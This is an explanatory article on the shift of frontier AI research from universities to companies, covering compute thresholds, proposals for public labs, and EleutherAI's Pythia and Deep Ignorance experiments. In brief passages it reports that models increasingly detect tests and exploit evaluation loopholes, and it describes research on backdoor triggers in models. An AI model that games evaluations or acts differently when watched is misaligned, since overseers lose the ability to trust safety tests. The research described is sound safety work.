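# Academic and public-interest research on frontier AI models

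## How frontier AI moved from universities to companies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Universities did much of the science that led to these models, but companies now build nearly all of them. Some researchers and policymakers want to move part of the work of building, testing and understanding them back to publicly accountable laboratories, meaning universities, public institutes and nonprofits that answer to public funders, a charter or academic norms rather than to shareholders. They argue that these laboratories make AI safer by building models, studying them in the open and releasing them. Some AI laws also exempt research from duties that others must meet, which is disputed because companies might find ways to claim the exemptions.

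### What a model is, and how much of it outsiders can see

A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers set through training. The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. A program feeds the model an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions of the next token. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions badly. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as helpful answers or refusals of dangerous requests. Throughout this process, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints.

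How much of a model outsiders can examine depends on what its developer releases. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and offers access through a website or an API, which lets other people's programs send text to the model and get text back. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves but can examine little else. If its answers change from one month to the next, they usually cannot tell whether the company retrained the model, rewrote its hidden instructions or added a filter.

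Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, examine its internal calculations as it produces an answer, and fine-tune it, even to remove its refusals. But the training data and code may still be secret, which leaves some questions that outsiders can't answer. For example, if the model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, nobody outside the company can check whether that advice was in its training text or the model pieced it together from harmless textbooks. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can search the text and find the checkpoint at which the ability first appears. They can also retrain from an earlier checkpoint without the suspect documents if they can pay for the computing, which is often difficult.

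Few prominent models are fully open. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and open-sourced it for only 4. The most common kind of release was access through an API, with 45 models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) classed 98 of the 149 foundation models (very large models that can serve many uses) released in 2023 as open, but a developer only had to release the weights to qualify, so the figure doesn't show how many were fully open.

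### What the counts show

Academia released more notable machine-learning models than industry until 2014, according to Stanford HAI, and industry has led since. In 2023, industry produced 51, academia 15, and collaborations between the two 21. For 2024, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lists 55 from industry, 5 from collaborations, and none from academia alone. The latest edition attributes 87 of the 95 models released in 2025 (91.6 percent) to industry, 1 to academia, and 5 to collaborations.

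These numbers all come from a database that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, compiles largely by hand. What counts as notable is therefore Epoch's decision. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the tests, and a model has to pass only one of them:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
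- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest;
- historical significance on a par with the above, or the judgment of Epoch's staff that the model is just as notable.

The tests for cost and users almost automatically favour companies. The rules have also become harder on universities. The July 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations and had no test for cost. Epoch's changelog does not date the change, so it is hard to say how much of academia's fall from 15 models to one resulted from the new rules. They probably don't account for most of it, since industry already led by more than three to one under the old rules.

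Counts for recent years can also change. Stanford HAI warns against reading too much into academia's count of zero for 2024, because a university paper may need years to collect its citations. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models. Stanford HAI's chart of releases showed 61 notable models for 2024 in one edition and 98 in the next. The 2026 edition reports a drop from 98 notable models in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but late additions could easily erase that difference. Epoch AI calls its coverage before 2010 quite sparse and says it draws on textbooks and reviews for those years, so academia's early lead rests on thinner data than industry's present one.

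A more serious gap for safety research is that the count leaves out most models built to answer a scientific question. *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, which Epoch gives as an example of a paper it excludes, used small models to study how results change with scale. It set no records, drew few citations and needed little computing. A laboratory could do good work of this kind for a decade and never appear in the count. The academic category also doesn't cover all publicly accountable research, because Epoch lists the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and state institutes such as Britain's Alan Turing Institute separately. Including them would change little, because only 2 models in 2025 came from outside industry, academia and their joint projects.

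Universities look much stronger in published research. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2023, Stanford HAI credits 42 to academia and 7 to industry alone. Part of that lead comes from company secrecy. Industry had 19 of the top 100 the year before, and Stanford HAI notes that many company laboratories now publish less often or disclose less.

### Why the work moved

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) credits academic researchers with inventing nearly all of AI's core technologies. Its best example is AlexNet, the image-recognition model that a University of Toronto group built in 2012. A major exception is the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models, which researchers at Google invented in 2017. Taking part has clearly become more expensive. Stanford HAI estimates that Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra took about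 a hundred million times as much computation to train as AlexNet. Klyman and colleagues estimate that the computing for Google's first transformer cost under $1,000, while Gemini Ultra's cost almost $200 million, which is the yearly budget of a whole university.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift in the journal *Science* in 2023. Most of their data stop in 2020 or 2021, so the article is now best read as history, but it shows that the change came before ChatGPT. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* restates the findings. The share of new AI PhDs going to industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to nearly 70 percent in 2020. Industry built 11 percent of the biggest models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, or standard tests, a company held the top place, alone or with a university, 26 percent of the time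 in 2013 and 90 percent in 2022. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that this happened because modern AI depends on data, skilled people and computing power, and companies could buy or collect more of each. In Canada, academic demand for the graphics chips that train models grew 25-fold from 2013, and the national computing platform could recently meet only a fifth of it.

Sources differ widely on how much larger company models are. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson say 29 times, while Klyman and colleagues say 50 times and add that companies have over 1,000 times more compute. These figures can all be true, because they measure different things. The first compares the average number of parameters in 2021 among image-recognition models tested on a single benchmark, ImageNet. The second describes "many" foundation models rather than an average, and the brief by Klyman and colleagues links to Epoch's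 table of models without explaining which ones it compared. The third compares institutions' computing power. As an example, the brief notes that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 Nvidia H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced 350,000, a ratio of nearly 1,200 to one. Comparing a different university with a different company changes the ratio a lot.

Parameter counts also understate the gap in effort, because developers usually train larger models on more text. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 50 times larger takes 2,500 times as much arithmetic to train. The amount of arithmetic is the better measure for most purposes, and lawmakers have adopted it.

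### Training compute and the two legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition, multiplication or the like. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate from two facts about the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it counts only the parameters used.

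Take Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions built with state backing. It has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table sets this beside estimates from Epoch AI for company models and beside the two legal thresholds.

| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Apertus |
|---|---|---|
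| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| New York threshold | 10²⁶ | 16 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 73 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 80 |

In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited the figure for Grok 4 as Epoch AI's largest estimate, and a year later Epoch AI still called Grok 4 the largest known training run. But Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, so there may well have been larger runs that outsiders cannot estimate.

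These estimates are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Even the records Epoch labels "confident", its best, are only meant to be accurate within a factor of three. But errors of that size would not close the gap. If Grok 4 had used a third of the estimated compute, it would still have used more than 25 times as much as Apertus.

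More compute does not guarantee a better model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, says that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, yet assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. So a factor of 80 in compute shows how unequal the resources are, but not how far apart the models are in ability.

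Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the developer. New York's RAISE Act uses 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the frontier models it covers. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, in March 2023, and training at that scale costs tens of millions of dollars. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, all from companies, although one of those companies, Saudi Aramco, is mostly state-owned.

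Only Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4 had training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP on that list. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The legal thresholds are fixed while the frontier moves, so a model can cross the EU's threshold and still be far from the frontier. Epoch AI accordingly defines a frontier model by rank, as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

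Apertus falls short of both the EU and New York thresholds. With the same 70 billion parameters, it would have reached the EU's if trained on about 24 trillion tokens, some 60 percent more text than it had, which is plausible for a well-funded public project. Reaching New York's would have taken about 240 trillion tokens.

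## The argument that publicly accountable laboratories should build models

No public laboratory is likely to match the largest company models soon, and those who want public laboratories to build models mostly admit this. Klyman and colleagues write that no university in the world can build a frontier system on a par with industry's. In June 2026, nearly 200 people from universities, government and industry met in Buffalo to discuss AI for the public good. Their joint text, *The Buffalo Statement for Public AI* (University at Buffalo, 2026), concedes that universities can't outspend the technology companies and calls on universities to "out purpose" them.

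So the argument has to be that models well below the frontier can still make AI safer, because of who builds them and how. It rests on four premises:

- Publicly accountable laboratories have no product to protect, so they can study and publish what a company might not. John Etchemendy, James Landay, Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning make this case in Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025).
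- Only the people who train a model can vary its data and watch it learn. Klyman and colleagues argue along these lines that academia must help to develop frontier AI if society is to understand it and use it safely.
- Open release lets other people check the results, as François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, maintain.
- Building models trains people whom regulators and the public need. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warn that society could otherwise lose the expertise to govern what the companies build.

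### Having no product to protect

The case for publicly accountable laboratories rests partly on growing secrecy at AI companies. Etchemendy and his co-authors note that Google DeepMind no longer publishes the technical details of its leading models and now holds papers back for six months. Meta has drastically cut the research unit that it once presented as its contribution to open science. Commercial pressure can also shape research even when no one suppresses results. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that work with no obvious financial return will always be "hard-pressed to compete internally with more obviously monetizable projects", and that this already affects which safety questions get studied.

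Companies still do safety research. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that the papers companies still publish tend to be about safety rather than about what their best models can do. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do the safety research that universities might have done. Universities can make a narrower contribution by publishing findings that companies have less incentive to release. For example, a company has good reason to study how to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice, but much less reason to publish evidence that the chatbot learned that advice from the company's own training text.

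University researchers also depend on the companies for money, chips and often their next job. Google gave $600,000 to Geoffrey Hinton's research group in Toronto shortly before announcing that it had bought his start-up, and DeepMind gave Oxford millions of dollars in research funding when it hired seven researchers with ties to the university. 이 describes both cases in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, an article in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by big technology companies attract more citations and are more insular in what they cite. This is evidence that funders influence what researchers pay attention to, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's results.

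The best reply is that dependence comes in degrees. A professor whose findings embarrass a sponsor may lose the next grant but normally keeps the job, while a company's employee cannot count on that. But this protection depends on the contract. If a company lends a laboratory computing power on the condition that it can veto papers, the laboratory has to protect the company's product.

### Training a model to find out why it behaves as it does

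Suppose a model agrees with whatever its users say. Someone who can only ask it questions can measure how often this happens. To find out whether a certain kind of text causes it, a researcher has to train two otherwise identical models, one with that text and one without, and compare them. Checkpoints saved during training show when the behavior first appears. Nobody can run this experiment on a finished model, even one with open weights, because it has already been trained on the text.

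For such experiments, the number of training runs matters more than their size, which suits a laboratory with little money. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The compute used for Apertus would be enough to train about 10,000 such models.

One objection is that small models may lack the behaviour that matters in large ones. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with over 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes safety tests less reliable. A model with a billion parameters may be too weak to do either, in which case researchers could not use it to study these behaviours.

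How serious this is depends partly on whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some do. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. On a ten-step task that earns credit only if every step is right, a model that gets each step right half the time passes about 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step it passes 11 percent of the time, and at 90 percent it passes 35 percent. Steady improvement looks like a leap because the pass rate stays near zero until the model gets most steps right. In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues rely on this result to argue that small models are good guides to large ones.

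If progress is smooth, a researcher may be able to forecast from small models what a larger one will do, but it's hard to develop a remedy for a behaviour that the small model shows once in a thousand attempts. Small models are therefore most useful for questions such as which training text a model learned a fact from, and least useful for questions about long, independent work by capable systems. A result from small models is best treated as a hypothesis about frontier models until someone has repeated it on larger models.

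Another doubt is whether academics discover anything new. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, claims that the top companies have already tried most of the ideas that academics try, often at a larger scale. This may well be true, but the essay treats it as a reason for more public research. Regulators can't use results that a company keeps private, and other scientists can't check them for mistakes.

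### Studying company models from outside

If frontier models pose the greatest risks, perhaps outsiders should study those models and leave building them to companies. This proposal has several advantages. Researchers would examine the systems people use, including the filters, hidden instructions and tools around the model, which no university replica would reproduce. They wouldn't need a training budget, and wouldn't add a competitor or release any weights. Some researchers go further and join a company. The Berkeley professor Anca Dragan said when she joined DeepMind that she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese report on academics leaving for industry.

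Outside researchers often lack the access that serious study requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what outside assessors may need to reach well-founded conclusions: versions of the model with fewer safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, its internal calculations, its training data and source code, and the company's records. Companies decide who gets access. It is often limited to sending text to the model and reading the answers, and it rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. Chandar and Frazier add that company staff work with models that are months ahead of any the public can use.

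If a law required better access, outside study would do much of what the advocates of building want. An auditor who could search the training data, for example, could check whether it contained a dangerous document. Finding out what the model would have been like without that document would still take another training run, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The case for building is therefore strongest for controlled experiments on training, while outside study is clearly better for judging whether a particular product is safe to release.

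### The proposal for small "analog" models

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the company Martian, propose a compromise in which any company that releases a frontier model must also release a small "analog" of it one to three months later. The company would train the analog on the same data, with the same objectives and a similar design. It would then distil the frontier model into the analog, which means training the analog to imitate the larger model's outputs. The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 percent of the frontier model's parameters, so a model with 1 trillion parameters would need an analog with 5 to 50 billion. Anyone could download the weights and study them under a permissive licence. If a company refused to release an analog, regulators could fine it or suspend its future releases.

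Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost for an analog with 8 billion parameters, using Amazon's prices for rented chips:

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the analog from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distil the frontier model into it | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Fine-tune it for safety | 700 | $8,603 |
| Host the weights for three years | – | $1,813 |
| Total | | $92,759 |

They put this at about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training budget, or 0.2 percent with staff.

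The estimate looks too low for what the proposal demands. With the same training data, an analog with 0.5 to 5 percent of the parameters would need about 0.5 to 5 percent of the compute, or $500,000 to $5 million for a $100 million training run. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this proportion but answer that the company can reuse its data annotation and training pipelines, which saves labour but doesn't reduce the compute needed. They based their figure on a project that set out to train a good model for about $100,000, which is a different task from training on a frontier model's full training data. However, a company that spends $100 million on one run can afford even $5 million.

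A bigger question is whether findings carry over from the analog to the original. The main evidence concerns steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Narmeen Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal, and colleagues studied models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. They found a vector that disabled the backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and translated it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. The trigger had worked nearly every time in these larger models, but with the translated vector it worked less than 5 percent of the time. Andrew Lee and colleagues moved vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion and got much the same effects as with vectors made for the larger model.

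These results are encouraging, but the largest step in size was a factor of eight, and an analog would have to stand in for a model 20 to 200 times its size. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may exist only in frontier models and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

If findings transfer well from an analog to a closed model, that would also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious users can search an open-weight model for weaknesses that also exist in similar closed models, and an analog is designed to be similar. To reduce this risk, the proposal includes a security evaluation before release and a delay of up to three months, but it's hard to see how an evaluation could rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet.

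Analogs would give universities small models that they can't build themselves, made with a frontier company's data and methods. Researchers could test remedies on an analog, but they couldn't search its training text, because the company would only have to describe its data in general terms. They also couldn't study how the model changed during training, because the proposal doesn't require the company to share intermediate checkpoints.

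### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

A publicly accountable laboratory lets others check its work by releasing its models openly, which is also the most dangerous part of the plan. François and colleagues wrote their defence of openness after a 2024 meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University organised. The co-authors came from universities and nonprofits, but also from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which release or host open models. They argue that open weights allow more scrutiny of a model and more ways to control what it does. For instance, some standard measures of a safety filter's accuracy require the probabilities behind its decisions, which many companies don't reveal. Developers who run their own copy of a model also know that a company can't change it without warning.

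Proponents also cite experience in computer security. Officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA describe a consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers, who will often get the tools anyway.

Bengio and colleagues accept many of the benefits of open weights. Institutions can study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and having more people examine a model makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. But users can also fine-tune away a model's refusals, and nobody can monitor what they do with their copies. If a dangerous ability is discovered after release, the developer can't withdraw the model. Websites that host it can take it down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on.

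The comparison with computer security may not hold. The makers of a program can usually fix a flaw that researchers publish, but there may be no quick fix if a model helps someone make a biological virus. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. François and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system, including filters and monitoring, at least as much as of the model. That is a good reason to build better filters, but someone who downloads the weights to do harm will run the model without them.

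The most persuasive defence of releasing a university's model is that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little danger to what existing models and other technology already make possible. Companies have released open-weight models that Bengio and colleagues placed less than a year behind the best closed ones. A weaker university model released today probably gives criminals little they couldn't already download. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

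This defence also gets weaker as public laboratories improve. As their models approach the frontier, researchers can learn more from them about frontier risks, but publishing the weights becomes more dangerous. A laboratory can ease this conflict by removing hazardous material from the training text before training, or by giving outside auditors full access first and then widening access in stages. If it finds that a model is too dangerous to publish, it can let vetted researchers examine it on the laboratory's own machines. That preserves some outside checking, though far fewer people can take part.

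### Training people who then leave

Etchemendy and his co-authors say that students should learn to develop large models by working in large teams, and that universities lack the computing power, data and software engineers to offer that training. The Buffalo statement also assumes that universities will prepare people to understand technological change. Neither text addresses how many of these people would work for regulators or the public, and many would probably go to AI companies.

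Researchers from the University of Chicago, the US Census Bureau and elsewhere followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019, 이 reports. The income of the top 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while top incomes at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Academics who moved to industry then published 65 percent fewer papers a year than similar colleagues who stayed, and produced 530 percent more patents. 凤凰网科技 adds that researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older ones, and that about 70 percent of those who left were still at companies five years later.

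These data end before ChatGPT's release, and the movement has continued since. The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at four leading companies, according to TuttoTech. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the reply on sudden abilities, was among those who left in 2026. He moved from Stanford to Meta after one of his doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. People have also left the Allen Institute for AI, which built the open model Olmo.

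Some of this movement to companies may help safety. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto professor, won the most prestigious prize in mathematics and minutes later announced that he would join OpenAI's safety division. People can also return to universities with knowledge they couldn't have gained there. But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects that most colleagues who take leave to work at companies will stay there, because it's hard to give up the computing power. A public laboratory that trains large teams would slow these departures only if it could also keep people, and would otherwise be training the companies' staff at public expense. Keeping them would take salaries and computing power that most universities can't provide.

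### Whether one more builder adds to the race

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers never to work at a frontier company. It argues that such companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable sooner, before anyone knows how to control it. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should ask whether a publicly accountable laboratory that built models would do the same.

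A model as far behind the frontier as Apertus gives companies little reason to hurry. The methods behind such models could still speed companies up, because a company can use a published technique for cheaper training the day it appears. Etchemendy and his co-authors describe with approval how industry turned open research into products, and their examples of open science include FlashAttention, a technique that makes models run faster. Upadhyay and colleagues list faster AI progress among the benefits of openness. For anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, these effects are drawbacks. A laboratory could limit them by concentrating on how models go wrong, though knowing why a model fails often helps others make a more capable one.

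The objection is much stronger against a public laboratory that tries to reach the frontier, as Klyman and colleagues would like academia to do. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A public laboratory at the frontier would be one more party that any slowdown had to include. It might be easier to restrain than a company, since a government could cut the laboratory's budget, but a government that had paid for a national champion might not want to.

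### Who can stop a university laboratory

The phrase "publicly accountable" suggests that someone can intervene if a laboratory behaves recklessly. At a university, several bodies have some power to intervene, but none is clearly responsible for doing so.

Public funders have real power over laboratories because they can refuse the next grant. *Meet the Researchers Leaving US Due to Trump's Funding Cuts*, an Associated Press story, reports that the Trump administration began dismantling the federal grant process in 2025 and tried to gain more political influence over which projects get money. The episode shows that a funder can use this power for reasons unrelated to safety. A laboratory that fears for its grants may avoid politically awkward findings, much as a company avoids findings that could hurt its business.

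University leaders can close a laboratory or take away its computers, but they cannot easily dismiss a tenured professor, because tenure exists to protect unpopular research. It protects a professor who insists on releasing a dangerous model as much as one who publishes bad news about a company's model.

The Buffalo statement points to universities' "time-tested institutional review mechanisms" as a pattern for governing AI. The best-known of these in the United States are the boards that protect study participants. Training a model on public text usually involves no participants, so such a board may never review the project. Committees that review work with dangerous pathogens would be a closer parallel, since they consider harm to people outside the study. The statement calls for mandatory transparency about training data and for human accountability in autonomous systems, but it does not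 name anyone who could halt a training run or block a release.

Laboratories that release fully open models do best on auditing, since outsiders can inspect everything that went into the models. But inspection after release can only expose a mistake, because the weights are already in circulation.

Companies do not set a high standard for safety. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary. But some AI laws now impose duties on companies and exempt universities. A public funder could fill part of this gap by requiring an independent review of each model it funds and giving the reviewers the power to keep the weights private.

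## Pythia and Deep Ignorance: models trained as experiments

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has trained two families of language models for scientific experiments that can't be run on a finished model. Pythia (2023) lets researchers track how models of different sizes learn from the same text. For Deep Ignorance (2025), EleutherAI and its partners tested whether a model trained on almost no text about biological threats would still lack that knowledge if someone downloaded and retrained it.

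### How Pythia works

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicates. They trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, and used the same text in the same order for the eight models for each version of the Pile.

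The Pythia researchers saved 154 checkpoints of each model. One is the model before any training, ten come from the first 512 steps, and the rest follow every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step is one adjustment of the parameters, made here after about every 2 million tokens. They also published a tool that reconstructs the exact sequence of training text, so anyone can look up which text a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

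Because of this uniformity, if the model with 6.9 billion parameters can do something that the one with 1 billion can't, different training data isn't the reason. No earlier public family of models allowed such comparisons. EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models had at least 30 checkpoints each, but they were trained on slightly different data in different orders.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance by using the same design at every size, even where other researchers thought it would hurt the small models. The models still matched comparable public models of the time. By the rule of thumb for training compute, all 16 together took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.4 percent of the compute used for Apertus. EleutherAI still relied on a company, Stability AI, for the computing.

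### Memorisation, term frequency and gender bias

Language models memorise some passages word for word, which is a problem if the passages are private. Biderman and colleagues expected models to memorise more of the text that appears late in training. To test this, they prompted a model with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly.

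The memorised sequences were spread evenly over training. They closely fitted a Poisson process, the pattern that would arise if every sequence had the same small chance of being memorised regardless of its position. A developer therefore can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or the end. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting it at the beginning anyway, so that developers can check an early checkpoint for memorisation while there is still time to stop training. They tested only the opening of each sequence and one length of passage, so the result may not hold for every kind of memorisation.

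In the second study, Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on questions about terms that appear often in their training text. They gave the models sums and trivia questions and counted how often the relevant numbers and names had appeared in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to correlate with frequency after about 65,000 steps, 45 percent of the way through training. Smaller models showed little correlation, and those below 1 billion parameters did badly on the tasks however common the terms were.

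This is only a correlation. The number 10, for instance, is both common in text and easy to multiply by. But if frequency does matter, a developer could estimate from the training text which facts a model of a given size will know, and perhaps remove any it shouldn't know.

To study gender bias, the Pythia researchers repeated the last 7 percent of training for models of four sizes, starting from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end. They kept the text and its order the same, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For one model, they also repeated the last 21 percent.

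At every size, the retrained models were less likely to choose the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Bias also fell on a second test, though the scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the test caused this. General language ability hardly changed.

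Only the pronouns differed, so they must have caused the change. Someone with just the finished weights could fine-tune a model on feminine pronouns, but this would add to the training text instead of replacing part of it, and the extra training might have effects of its own.

### What later researchers did with Pythia

Researchers have since used Pythia to study memorisation, bias and how models learn, according to *PolyPythias* (2025). That project added nine training runs for each of five small model sizes, with different random starting points, and about 7,000 checkpoints. Researchers can use these to check whether a finding about one model was due to chance.

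*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used the extra runs to trace how parts of a model learn to handle words with several meanings. Some of the models were small enough to run on a laptop. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared pairs of models at 29 moments in training to measure how closely their internal representations line up. The models in each pair differed only in their random starting point.

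Researchers still use Pythia partly because newer models have fewer early checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) needed checkpoints from around step 1,000. Olmo 3's first stage of training had no checkpoints between the start and that step, and SmolLM3, another open model, had one only every 40,000 steps. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) also used Pythia for its uniform design and frequent checkpoints, which made it unnecessary to train new models.

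Most of this work is basic science. It helps safety indirectly, by explaining how training text shapes a model, and it uses models that are very weak by current standards. Deep Ignorance applied the same approach to a specific danger.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered the training text

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals, so in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer could instead stop an open-weight model from learning dangerous facts. The team came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

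They measured what they call proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Experts had already written a public multiple-choice test of it, WMDP-Bio, and collected a set of relevant scientific papers. The filter worked in three steps:

1. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers. The team discarded terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178.
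2. A program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two passed straight through, and these made up about 92 percent of the web text.
3. A small classifier, which the team had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those that looked relevant.

In a test, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The classifier was meant to keep those irrelevant documents from being filtered out.

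O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia design. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more question-and-answer examples. The control model trained on all of this text, unfiltered. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the first stage and 9.4 percent in the second. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in the first stage but used the classifier in the second, removing 5 percent. They repeated a little of the filtered text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

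The team also tested whether filtering worked better than existing safeguards. They applied circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of sensitive text, to the unfiltered model.

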